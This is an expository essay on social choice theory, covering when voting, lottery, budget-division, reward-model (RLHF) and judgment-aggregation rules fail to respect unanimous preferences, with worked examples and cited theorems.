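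| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | c | d |
| Second | b | a | a |
| Third | c | b | b |
| Fourth | d | d | c |

Anti-plurality gives an option one point for each voter who does not rank it last, so it can choose an option that everyone likes less than another. Suppose three voters all prefer a to b, nobody ranks either last, and every other option is last for someone. Then a and b tie with three points each, and b has an even chance of winning if the voters draw lots. Anti-plurality can even fail to elect a shared favourite outright. If every voter ranks a first, b second and c last, then a and b tie for first.

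Plurality also gives equal points for different places, but those places all score zero, so a dominated option still can't win. However, plurality fails even group unanimity when it is used to rank all the options. If every voter submits a, b, c, plurality ranks a first and ties b and c at zero.

The Formula One championship's points system, which Brandt and colleagues include among their scoring rules, behaves like plurality in this respect. It gives 25 points for a win, 18 for second place and so on down to one point for tenth. A driver who finishes behind the same rival in every race can't win the championship on points. But a driver who finishes eleventh in every race and one who finishes last in every race both end the season with zero points.

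Several other rules are also safe. In the table below, every voter prefers x to y.

| Rule | How it finds a winner | Why y can't win |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative vote | Drops the option with the fewest first places, then repeats with the rest | y has no first places while x remains. If x goes out with no first places either, nobody's first choice changes, so y still has none and goes out before any option that has some. |
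| Coombs | Drops the option with the most last places, then repeats | x has no last places while y remains, so it can't go out before y. |
| Nanson | Drops every option with a below-average Borda score, then repeats | x always scores more than y, so x never goes out before y. |
| Simpson | Elects the option whose worst result against any other is least bad | y loses to x by every vote, the worst result possible. At least one option is undominated and does better. |
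| Kemeny | Finds the collective ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences of the voters, and elects its top option | In any ranking with y above x, swapping the two increases the agreement. |

The argument for Kemeny's rule takes one more step, because swapping x and y also changes how they compare with any option z that lies between them. The swap changes the order from y, z, x to x, z, y. Anyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, and anyone who prefers z to x also prefers z to y. So the swap loses no agreement on these pairs, and it gains every voter's agreement on x and y.

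Felsenthal checked 17 voting procedures against 14 kinds of paradox and found only three that can elect a dominated candidate: sequential majority voting, Schwartz's method, and approval voting. Schwartz's method selects the same options as the top cycle when no pairwise vote is tied. In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Felsenthal's example for approval voting is the profile used above for anti-plurality, with each voter approving their top three. The dominated candidate wins there only if a tie is broken in its favor. Anti-plurality, which the survey doesn't include, fails by the same standard.

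Plurality passes this test but can elect a candidate whom a majority of voters rank last. Of the 17 procedures, only Copeland's, Kemeny's and Duncan Black's avoid all the failures that Felsenthal considers especially intolerable. Black's procedure elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

### Does it matter if the failure is rare?

With three voters, four options and no ties, there are 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 possible profiles. For any given order of votes, sequential majority voting elects a dominated option in 12 of them. In all 12, the voters hold the three rankings in the first example, or the same rankings with a and b exchanged. If every profile is equally likely, this happens about once in 1,150 elections.

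Such a choice becomes even rarer with more voters, because random rankings hardly ever all place one option above another. The chance that 20 voters with random rankings all prefer one given option to another is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Four options allow twelve such preferences, so the chance that the voters unanimously hold any of them is less than one in 87,000. In 1974, Fishburn reported simulations with randomly generated rankings and concluded that the more extreme forms of the paradox are exceedingly unlikely in practice.

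These figures are a poor guide to actual committees, whose members agree much more often than random rankings do. For example, they may all prefer a clean version of a bill to one with a drafting error. But the failure also requires majority preferences that form a cycle, and cycles seem to be less common in practice than under random rankings. With a very large number of random voters, Miller puts the chance of having no Condorcet winner at about 9 percent for three options and about half for 11. But he describes random rankings as in effect a worst case for cycles, and reports that researchers have found very few clear examples, partly because they rarely have complete rankings to examine.

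One of Miller's examples comes from the US Congress in the 1950s. Representative Adam Clayton Powell regularly proposed amendments that would deny federal money to states that practised racial discrimination. Miller describes the preferences over a bill for federal aid to schools like this:

| | Northern Democrats | Southern Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | amended bill | original bill | no bill |
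| Second | original bill | no bill | amended bill |
| Third | no bill | amended bill | original bill |

No group had a majority, so the amended bill would beat the original bill, the original bill would beat no bill, and no bill would beat the amended bill. Political scientists disagree about whether this and similar cases were real cycles. But if they were, adding just one more option could produce a dominated winner. Suppose someone had also proposed a slightly botched version of the amended bill, which every member ranked just below the proper one. Congress could then have rejected the amended bill in favour of no bill, no bill in favour of the original, and the original in favour of the botched version.

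Campbell (1977), in *Computational Criteria for Voting Systems*, judged sequential majority voting to be the best method of collective decision, despite knowing that it can choose an option that everyone likes less than another. Campbell added computational criteria to the usual normative ones and chose a consistent set that seemed more important than the rest. No method can satisfy both that whole set and the Pareto condition, and Campbell argued for leaving out the Pareto condition.

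With ten options, the procedure takes nine votes, whereas comparing every pair takes 45, and nobody has to rank all ten options. A group can also keep using it indefinitely by putting each new proposal to a vote against its last choice. If the group has chosen d, somebody can propose a again, and a will win unanimously. But b then beats a, so the same series of votes can start over.

A series of unanimous improvements may never reach the best option. In a note, *Computational Criteria for Voting Systems* gives a referee's example in which everyone wants as much of a government's budget as possible to go to hospitals. The proposals are to give hospitals a half, two-thirds, three-quarters and so on. Everyone prefers each proposal to the one before, but the series never reaches the whole budget, which everyone thinks best. To avoid this, the paper requires each proposal to differ from the previous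 one by some minimum amount.

Felsenthal takes the opposite view from Campbell, and calls electing a dominated candidate a "cardinal sin" that disqualifies a procedure however rarely it happens. The survey's main support for this is that it seems to be widely accepted. A practical reply to Campbell is that a group can prevent the failure quite easily. After the series of votes produces a winner, the chair goes through the other options one at a time and asks whether everyone prefers that option to the current winner. If so, it becomes the current winner. One pass through the list leaves the group with an undominated option. Everyone prefers each replacement to the option it replaced, so if some option z dominated the final winner, it would also have dominated the current winner when its turn came. Then z would have taken over, and any later winner would have had to dominate z.

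In the three-voter example, the repair replaces d with a. With ten options, it adds at most nine questions to the nine votes, far fewer than the 45 votes needed to compare every pair. Campbell's impossibility result implies that the repaired procedure must violate one of the other conditions in the preferred set. To defend the original procedure, one would have to show that this condition matters more than a unanimous preference.

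### When the rule uses a lottery

Efficiency can make ties unavoidable. Suppose three voters rank four options, from best to worst, as a, b, c, x; c, a, b, x; and b, c, a, x. The positions of a, b and c are symmetrical, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can't choose one of them over the other two. If it must name a single winner, it can only name x, which everybody ranks last. To be efficient, it has to declare a three-way tie between a, b and c. Brandt and colleagues give the general result that no efficient rule that treats voters alike and options alike can always name a single winner if the number of voters is divisible by some whole number greater than one and no greater than the number of options.

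Groups often settle such ties by drawing lots, and some rules use a lottery from the start. Such a lottery is efficient *after the draw*, or ex post, if every option it might select is efficient. It is efficient *before the draw*, or ex ante, if there is no other lottery that everyone would prefer.

For example, suppose one voter ranks three options a, y, b and another ranks them b, y, a. A coin toss between a and b is efficient after the draw, because each option is one voter's favourite. But if both voters value their first choice at 10, y at 8 and their last choice at 0, the coin toss is worth an average of 5 to each, so both would prefer y for certain. If they valued y at only 2, both would prefer the coin toss, and choosing y for certain would be inefficient before the draw.

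The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings can't take account of which lottery the voters prefer. Theorists therefore often count one lottery as better for a voter only if it gives her at least as high a chance of getting her first choice, of getting one of her top two, and so on down her ranking, and a higher chance in at least one of these comparisons. Such a lottery has a higher expected value for her whatever numbers she attaches to the options, as long as they fit her ranking. By this test, neither the coin toss nor y is better for either voter.

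Some lotteries are inefficient before the draw even by this strict test. In 2001 Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin gave an example with four people who each receive one of four objects. Two of them rank the objects a, b, c, d, and the other two rank them b, a, d, c. Under *random serial dictatorship*, the four draw an order at random and take turns to choose their favourite among the objects that are left. The first two always take a and b. Anyone who chooses first gets her first choice. Someone who chooses second gets hers with probability 2/3, since she misses it only if the person before her has the same ranking. The last two people divide c and d in the same way. For all four people, the probabilities are:

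| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| A better lottery | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

A coin toss within each pair can produce the better lottery. In the first pair, the winner gets a and the loser gets c; in the second, the winner gets b and the loser gets d. Everyone now has a better chance of getting their first choice, the same chance of getting one of their top two, and no risk of getting their last.

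Yet every allocation that random serial dictatorship can produce is efficient. If the first pair choose first and second, the second of them has to settle for b, but nobody with an object she prefers would want to swap it for hers. If the other pair choose first and second, one of them has to settle for a in the same way. Before the draw, both pairs would gladly trade their chance of the object they like second best for a greater chance of their favourite, because each pair's second choice is the other's favourite. Once the order is known, only one pair has anything to give up, so the trade is no longer possible.

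Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed the *probabilistic serial* rule, which produces the better lottery here. It works as if everyone ate their favourite remaining object at the same speed, and the share of an object that a person eats is their probability of getting it. The first pair eat half of a each while the second pair eat half of b each, and then they move on to c and d. The resulting lottery is always efficient before the draw if people rank the objects without ties. But people can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings, depending on how much they value each object. Random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof, because no one can influence their place in the order or do better than take their favourite remaining object when their turn comes.

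In 2018 Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Manuel Eberl and Christian Geist studied voting rules that assign a lottery over the options to every profile of rankings, including rankings with ties, and that treat all voters equally and all options equally. They proved that if there are at least four voters and four options, no such rule is both strategy-proof and efficient before the draw. This holds even for a very weak form of strategy-proofness, which forbids only false rankings that give the voter a better lottery by the strict test above.

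A computer did much of the proof. The four researchers wrote the problem for four voters and four options as a set of logical and arithmetical constraints, and a program found that no rule satisfies them all. They then turned this result into a proof that a separate program verified. The result extends to larger cases because a suitable rule for more voters and options could also be used for four of each, by adding options that the original four voters all rank last and voters who are indifferent between all the options.

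The conflict between strategy-proofness and efficiency depends on ties. If everyone submits a ranking without ties, a group can pick one voter at random and choose that voter's favourite. This is strategy-proof, because a voter's ranking matters only when she is picked, and she gets whatever she puts first. It is also efficient before the draw. A better lottery would have to make every voter's favourite at least as likely as it already is. But the favourites already share all the probability, so none can become more likely unless another becomes less likely.

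## What does respecting agreement mean when evaluators give scores or comparisons?

A rule can respect an agreement only if the inputs show it. Rankings always do, because if everyone prefers a to b, every ranking has a above b. Approval ballots often don't, because a voter marks each option she finds acceptable, and voters who all prefer a to b may still approve both. The same ballots could come from voters who all prefer b to a, or who disagree.

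No rule based on approval ballots can satisfy pairwise unanimity for voters' underlying preferences. When everyone approves both a and b, a rule that ranks a above b does so even if everyone prefers b, and a rule that ties them violates unanimity whenever everyone prefers the same one. If a and b are the only options, the rule can't guarantee an efficient winner either.

A fair test of such a rule has to use the ballots themselves. Suppose that everyone who approves b also approves a, and that at least one voter approves a but not b. If we read each ballot as a ranking with two levels, strong Pareto requires the rule to put a above b. Approval voting passes this test, because a must have more approvals. In the earlier example where approval voting could elect a dominated option after a tie, every voter had approved both options, so the ballots didn't record their agreement.

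### Dividing a budget by scores

Numerical scores contain more information than approvals or rankings. *Settling the Score* considers groups that have to divide money or time and ask each member to propose a division. Two people at a conference may both want talks to get the most time, then panels, then social events, but still want quite different splits, such as 75%, 15% and 10% for one and 40%, 35% and 25% for the other.

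Each proposal consists of shares that add up to 1, and so does the result. Two conditions then apply to one option at a time:

- *Score-unanimity*: if every evaluator proposes the same share for an option, the option gets that share.
- *Range-respect*: an option never gets less than the lowest share that anyone proposed for it, or more than the highest.

Range-respect implies score-unanimity, because if everyone proposes 0.4, the lowest and highest proposals are both 0.4.

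Pareto optimality also depends on how evaluators compare divisions that nobody proposed. *Settling the Score* measures an evaluator's dissatisfaction by adding up the gaps between the shares in her proposal and those in the result. A division is Pareto optimal if no other division reduces one evaluator's dissatisfaction without increasing someone else's.

Pareto optimality implies range-respect. If a town council spends a larger share on street cleaning than anyone proposed, some other item, say public safety, must get less than evaluator 1 proposed, since her shares and the council's both add up to 1. Moving a small amount from street cleaning to public safety brings street cleaning closer to everyone's proposal by the full amount moved, and no one can lose more than that amount on public safety. Evaluator 1 gains on both items, so the original division was not Pareto optimal. A similar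 argument applies if an item gets less than anyone proposed.

Many natural rules fail even score-unanimity. Suppose one evaluator proposes 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for three options, and another proposes 0.8, 0 and 0.2.

| Rule | Result | Satisfies score-unanimity and range-respect in general? | Pareto optimal in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Least total dissatisfaction | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
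| Least dissatisfaction for the worst-off evaluator | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Median, rescaled | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | No | No |
| Highest score, rescaled | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | No | No |
| Lowest score, rescaled | 1, 0, 0 | No | No |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 1, 0, 0 | No | No |
| Independent markets | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | No | No |

Rescaling causes most of these failures. The highest scores here are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2, so the rule has to reduce all three to make them add up to 1. The median rule keeps the shared 0.8 here but can fail with three evaluators and four options. If all three evaluators propose 0.4 for the first option and each gives the remaining 0.6 to a different one of the others, the medians are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, and rescaling raises the first option's score from 0.4 to 1.

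The independent markets rule fails for a different reason. With two evaluators, it takes the median, for each option, of their two scores and three artificial ones, 0, t and 2t, and raises t until the medians add up to 1. Here this happens at t = 0.3, when the median for the first option is 0.6. The artificial scores make the rule strategy-proof. They also ensure that if each evaluator wants to spend the whole budget on one option, each option's share of the budget matches its share of supporters. *Settling the Score* cites a theorem that no rule can combine these two properties with Pareto optimality. But if everyone can see that both evaluators asked for 80%, a result of 60% will be hard to defend.

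The average always stays within the range of the proposals, but it isn't always Pareto optimal. Suppose three evaluators divide £60,000 among three projects, and each judges a result by adding up how far it is from her proposal on each project. Their proposals, in thousands, are 0, 30, 30; 30, 30, 0; and 0, 0, 60. The average is 10, 20, 30. If the group chose 0, 30, 30 instead, the first evaluator would get exactly what she proposed and the other two would be no less satisfied.

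The case for the average is still strong because, with at least three options, it is the only rule that satisfies score-unanimity, treats evaluators alike and makes each option's share depend only on the scores for that option. The last condition corresponds to independence for rankings, which leads to dictatorship when combined with group unanimity.

### Should a shared probability stay the same?

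Probabilities for a set of exclusive possibilities also add up to 1, so the same rules can combine forecasts. But score-unanimity is much less convincing for forecasts. Suppose two people both start with a probability of 0.5 that a claim is true, then each sees different evidence and moves to 0.8. If they pool their evidence, they should end up above 0.8, but score-unanimity requires the combined forecast to stay at 0.8.

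A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Since both people started at even odds, each one's evidence multiplied the odds by 4. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false, together they multiply the odds by 16, which gives a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. Averaging gives 0.8, as does every other rule that satisfies score-unanimity.

If both people relied on the same evidence, 0.8 is correct, because that evidence should be counted only once. If their evidence is independent and they started from the same probability, the pooled odds are the product of their two odds divided by the starting odds. If both started at 0.8, neither has learned anything that changes the odds, and the pooled probability is 0.8. If both started at 0.9 and their evidence moved them down to 0.8, the pooled probability is about 0.64. If their evidence moved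 them from 0.9 down to 0.7, it is about 0.38, so the claim is probably false even though both think it is probably true.

The budget example also looks different if its numbers are probabilities. Suppose two detectives have three suspects, one of whom is guilty. Each detective puts the probability that the first suspect is guilty at 0.8, but one has ruled out the third suspect and the other has ruled out the second. Together they should be certain that the first suspect is guilty. The rules that returned 1, 0, 0 were absurd ways to divide a budget, but they give the right answer here.

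If everyone proposes the same budget, adopting it gives them all exactly what they want, so the group has no reason to change it. If everyone reports the same probability, the group needs to know where the evidence came from before deciding whether to keep that number, because a probability summarises evidence.

### Agreement about how often to choose something

Probabilities can also describe how often someone chooses an option. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) uses such probabilities to restate a 1955 argument by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

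In the 2024 version, each agent chooses from a menu with certain probabilities. An agent might be a type of consumer whose members choose differently. If every agent chooses A more often than B, a social planner must do so too. The planner must also match other statements about choice probabilities on which all the agents agree. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that a planner satisfies this principle exactly when the planner's choice probabilities are a weighted average of the agents'. It is easy to see that weighted averages preserve agreement. For example, if every agent chooses A at least twice as often as B, so does any weighted average.

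The principle can't cover every statement on which the agents agree. If one agent always chooses A and another always chooses B, they agree in never choosing at random, but a planner who gives weight to both must choose at random. When each agent always chooses her favourite, the planner in effect draws an agent at random, possibly with unequal chances, and lets that agent decide.

This approach doesn't require the planner to compare how strongly different people feel. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey use it to defend judging a price change by its median effect on consumers, instead of the average effect that economists usually use. Ranking policies by the median effect violates Harsanyi's original principle but not the new one.

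### Fitting one reward to many people's comparisons

Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses from a language model, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model* that scores each response. They then train the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the people disagree, the reward model acts as an aggregation rule, combining their conflicting comparisons into a single set of scores.

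The usual method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring a to b depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If one reward is higher by about 1.39, that response has an 80% probability. Developers choose the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable. This is the same as minimising the sum of log(1 + e^−d) over all comparisons, where d is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. The method treats disagreement as noise around a single true set of rewards.

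Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider a reward model that can give each response any reward and is fitted to the share of people who prefer each response to each other one. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Responses with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so the model ranks responses as the Borda count does and therefore satisfies pairwise unanimity.

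But a useful reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. It does this by calculating the reward from a response's features, which limits the rankings it can produce. In the simplest case the reward is *linear*: the model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order of that feature, but it can't produce the other four tie-free rankings.

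### How the fit can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear Bradley–Terry model can violate pairwise unanimity even when every evaluator's own ranking comes from a linear reward. Their example has three responses and a near-copy of each. With specific numbers, it looks like this:

| Response | Features | Reward for evaluators 1 and 2 | Reward for evaluator 3 | Fitted reward |
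|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1.5 | −2 | 0.94 |
| a′ | 1.99, 1 | 1.4975 | −1.99 | 0.93 |
| b | 1, 1 | 1.25 | −1 | 0.47 |
| b′ | 0.99, 1 | 1.2475 | −0.99 | 0.47 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | −0.005 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evaluators 1 and 2 both give the first feature a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 1, and evaluator 3 gives them weights of −1 and 0. All three prefer c′ to c, and they split two to one on every other pair. The best fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and almost ignores the second, so it ranks c above c′.

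Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. If the evaluators agreed on everything, the model could multiply all its weights by a large number and fit every comparison almost perfectly. When they disagree, a large difference in reward adds a lot to the loss, because it makes the minority's comparisons very improbable. This in effect limits how large the model can make its reward differences overall, and comparisons between very different responses have the most influence over how it distributes them. Since c and c′ are almost identical, ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

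The error in the example is tiny, but Halpern and colleagues point out that when training strongly favours high rewards, a small gap in reward can greatly change how often the system gives each response.

The theorem covers a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the published proof, but the result still holds after the correction.

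Other rules that respect unanimity for ordinary rankings can also violate it when their output must be linear. The proof for Kemeny's rule relied on swapping two misplaced options, but there may be no linear reward that produces the swapped ranking. Ge and colleagues show that the rule can then violate unanimity. They also prove that every linear rule based only on which option wins each majority comparison violates pairwise unanimity. A linear ranking sometimes has to reverse at least one majority preference, and these rules have no information about which majorities are unanimous.

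A proposed rule called *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (Pareto optimality) considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the options that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority victories, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. In the example, it returns the ranking of evaluators 1 and 2. If a linear reward can represent each evaluator's ranking, as the rule assumes, then a suitable ranking always exists, because each evaluator's own ranking respects every unanimous preference. Applying the rule also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, but in practice each person compares only a few pairs.

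### Adding the evaluators' rewards

Another solution is to add up the evaluators' own rewards, with a positive weight for each evaluator. If everyone gives c′ a higher reward than c, then c′ also has the higher weighted sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses such a sum as the collective reward and cites Harsanyi's theorem in support.

Harsanyi's reasoning also explains what is wrong with the fitted reward in the example. If everyone likes some change in features, a linear reward respects all possible unanimous preferences only if it is a weighted sum of the evaluators' rewards with no negative weights. The fitted feature weights, 0.47 and almost 0, can't come from such a sum, because evaluators 1 and 2 give the first feature only a quarter of the weight they give the second, and any positive weight on evaluator 3 makes the first feature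 count for less.

The evaluators' rewards are hard to find because a ranking doesn't show how strongly someone feels, and developers usually have comparisons from many people mixed together. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) tries to recover the population's average utility from such data. For a linear reward, it needs to find only the relative sizes of the weights, since doubling them all leaves the ranking unchanged.

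### More flexible models and better data

The unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity, so a more flexible reward model might seem to solve the problem. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend current practice along these lines in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They leave rewards unrestricted and replace the comparisons on each pair with the majority verdict. The fit then ranks responses by their number of majority victories, as Copeland's rule does, and satisfies pairwise unanimity if every evaluator has ranked all the responses. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem of Ge and colleagues, which is about linear rewards.

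Xiao and colleagues also consider data in which only one person judges each pair, so every recorded preference is trivially unanimous. If the judgments form a cycle, with x above y, y above z and z above x, no ranking can respect all three, and the model gives x, y and z equal rewards.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model can still reverse a unanimous preference if its flexibility has a fixed limit. For any fixed degree d, they construct an example with three evaluators and d(d + 1) + 2 responses in which the best-fitting polynomial of the features does this. The example needs four responses for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitably bounded weights, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks. A developer can avoid any particular counterexample by using a larger model,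 but there is always another counterexample, with more responses, for that model.

A reward model must give two responses the same reward if they have the same features, even if everyone prefers one of them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features reduce this kind of error but can reveal more cycles in people's combined preferences, which no set of rewards can fit. In their experiments, an intermediate number of features often worked best.

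Changing the data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between responses evenly, the compared responses are always the same distance apart, and at least two evaluators weigh the features differently. Each evaluator's part of the loss then depends only on the overall size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and her own. If the fitted weights went against a change that every evaluator likes, turning them far enough towards that change would bring them closer to every evaluator's weights and reduce the loss, so they couldn't have been the best fit.

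Real comparisons don't cover all directions evenly, though developers could give more weight to rare kinds of comparison or collect more of them. Even with equal coverage, the fit can fail if the distances vary, but the distances are easy to adjust.

Hollender and Kraiczy think respecting agreement matters most when the evaluators are principles. Some developers train models on comparisons made according to written principles, such as being helpful or avoiding harm. Unanimous preferences are rare among many human evaluators but much more common among three principles. A violation then gives a higher reward to a response that is worse than another by every principle.

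Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often violations occur in real data. They sampled 500 elections at a time from a collection of 2,710. In each election, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers described each statement by 768 features. On average, a linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. This method doesn't assume that a linear reward can represent anyone's ranking. It allows a small correction to each statement's linear reward, and chooses the weights to keep both the corrections and the linear part's errors small. Only the linear part can score new statements, so the percentages count its errors without the corrections. But the method chose its weights using the same comparisons, so the percentages don't show which model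 would do better on new statements.

### When the result is a mix of responses

A language model can give different people different responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, look for a rule that assigns a probability to each response and gives groups with different favourites an influence related to their size. Drawing an evaluator at random and using her favourite would do this perfectly and efficiently, in the Pareto sense, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to implement this rule.

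Comparison data can fail to show which options people rank first. If two evaluators rank three responses a, b, c and c, b, a, every comparison is tied one to one. Every comparison is also tied if they rank them b, a, c and c, a, b, but now b is someone's favourite and a is nobody's. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first places are compatible with the comparisons and choose probabilities that suit this whole range. Their method satisfies Pareto efficiency and guarantees each group some influence, though not always its exact share. Unlike approval ballots, however, comparisons always reveal a unanimous preference between two options, provided that everyone has compared them.

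## How can voting on separate issues or reasons overturn a unanimous verdict?

A group can split a decision into parts, vote on each part, and let the results determine the whole. A court may vote on each element of a legal claim, and an electorate may vote on several measures on the same day. Even if the majority gets its way on every part, every evaluator may oppose the overall outcome.

### Three judges who all reject a claim

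Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes three judges deciding whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, the defendant owes them if and only if three premises hold: the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused the harm through that negligence.

| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
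| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each premise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by law |

Each judge rejects one premise, so each would deny damages. But each rejects a different one, so every premise gets two votes out of three. If the panel decides each premise by majority and then applies the law, it has to award damages.

This is an extreme case of the *discursive dilemma*, which Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986. Their work gave rise to *judgment aggregation*, the study of how groups can combine yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions. Dietrich and List (2026) give a milder example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Three experts consider whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether it will be ice-free. One expert accepts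 all three propositions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Majorities therefore accept the first two propositions but reject the third, which follows from them. In this example, unlike the extreme case, one expert accepts the conclusion that the group's premises imply. Nehring finds it unsurprising that attention to reasons can change a majority's decision, but he thinks a decision that nobody supports is much harder to justify.

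In the tort case, the panel can avoid the conflict by accepting a premise only if more than two thirds of the judges accept it. Fewer than a third of the judges then reject each accepted premise. If the panel accepts all three premises, the judges who reject at least one of them make up less than the whole panel, so at least one judge accepts all three and favours damages. With K premises that must all hold, more than 1 − 1/K of the judges must accept a premise for the panel to accept it.

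"More than two thirds" means all the judges on a panel of three and seven on a panel of nine. On the larger panel, three judges who reject the same premise can therefore block damages that the other six would award. The higher threshold protects unanimous verdicts but can overturn the verdict of a large majority.

### When no threshold works

Nehring then asks which other verdicts a group can protect in this way. He considers rules that decide each premise only from the votes on that premise, follow a unanimous vote on it, and never reject a premise because more evaluators accept it. If a positive verdict requires at least L of K premises, the results are:

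| Premises required | A rule that never overrides a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|
| All K | Accept a premise if more than 1 − 1/K of the evaluators do |
| Any one of K | Accept a premise if at least 1/K of the evaluators do |
| Two of three | Majority voting, with an odd number of evaluators |
| L of K, with K at least 4 and L strictly between 1 and K | Only a dictatorship |

When the verdict is positive if at least two of three premises are accepted and negative otherwise, majority voting on the premises never produces a verdict that nobody supports. This is because any two majorities share at least one member. If the group accepts two premises, someone accepts them both and therefore favours a positive verdict. The same reasoning shows that if the group rejects two premises, someone favours a negative verdict.

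Suppose six evaluators vote separately on four premises, and a positive verdict requires at least two premises to pass. Whatever vote thresholds the panel chooses, it will override a unanimous verdict in some cases. If two of the premises could each pass with three votes, three evaluators might accept only one of these and the other three only the other. Nobody would think that two premises hold, but the panel would accept both. To avoid this, at least three of the four premises must need four votes or more. But then each of those three premises might be accepted by a different pair of evaluators, while all six accept the fourth. Everyone would think that two premises hold, but the panel would accept only the fourth. Nehring's theorem shows that giving some evaluators more weight than others doesn't help either, unless one of them decides everything.

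The theorem also covers verdicts that don't depend on a simple count. If no premise is necessary or sufficient alone, and the verdict depends on at least five premises, every non-dictatorial rule of this kind can override a unanimous verdict. With four premises, a few structures avoid this. For example, majority voting never overrides a unanimous verdict if the verdict requires either both a and b or both c and d.

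When some premises are necessary or sufficient by themselves, the group may have to give individuals a lot of power. Suppose a claim succeeds if premise a holds, or if at least two of b, c and d hold. One judge accepts b and d, another accepts c and d, and a third accepts only a. All three favour the claim, but majority voting would accept only d, so the claim would fail. A rule that treats the judges alike has to decide b, c and d by majority, so it can respect the unanimous verdict only by accepting a on a single judge's vote.

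### Should the group follow its unanimous verdict?

Nehring argues that a unanimous verdict should prevail when people are deciding about their own interests, but not necessarily when they share responsibility for someone else's. For example, suppose two investors will share the profits from a project. It pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. They should invest if the chance of success is above 10%.

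| | First event | Second event | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Investor 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Group, averaging each event | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both investors would turn the project down, but the averages favour it. If they had started from even odds and seen different, independent evidence, then after sharing it they should also put each event at 50%, and both would want to invest. Nehring rules this out by assuming that they have already shared everything they know and still disagree.

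Under that assumption, each investor thinks the group's 25% is wrong, and investing would overrule both of them about their own money. Nehring gives two reasons not to do this. The investors' disagreement may not mean that either is irrational, and even if it does, people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. Some economists are unconvinced, because the investors agree only because their beliefs conflict. But there is no obvious third party on whose behalf the group could overrule them. Shared reasons can help to justify a decision to a minority that dislikes it, but here both investors already want to decline.

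Suppose the same two people are trustees managing a child's money. Their wishes no longer count in themselves, and their estimates matter only as information. Nehring argues that their agreement about the project then adds no information beyond their estimates of the two events. If one trustee had put both events at 90% and the other both at 10%, they would have disagreed about the project (81% against 1%), but the group would still have had one high and one low estimate for each event. If evidence about one event has no bearing on the other, it shouldn't matter which trustee gave which estimate.

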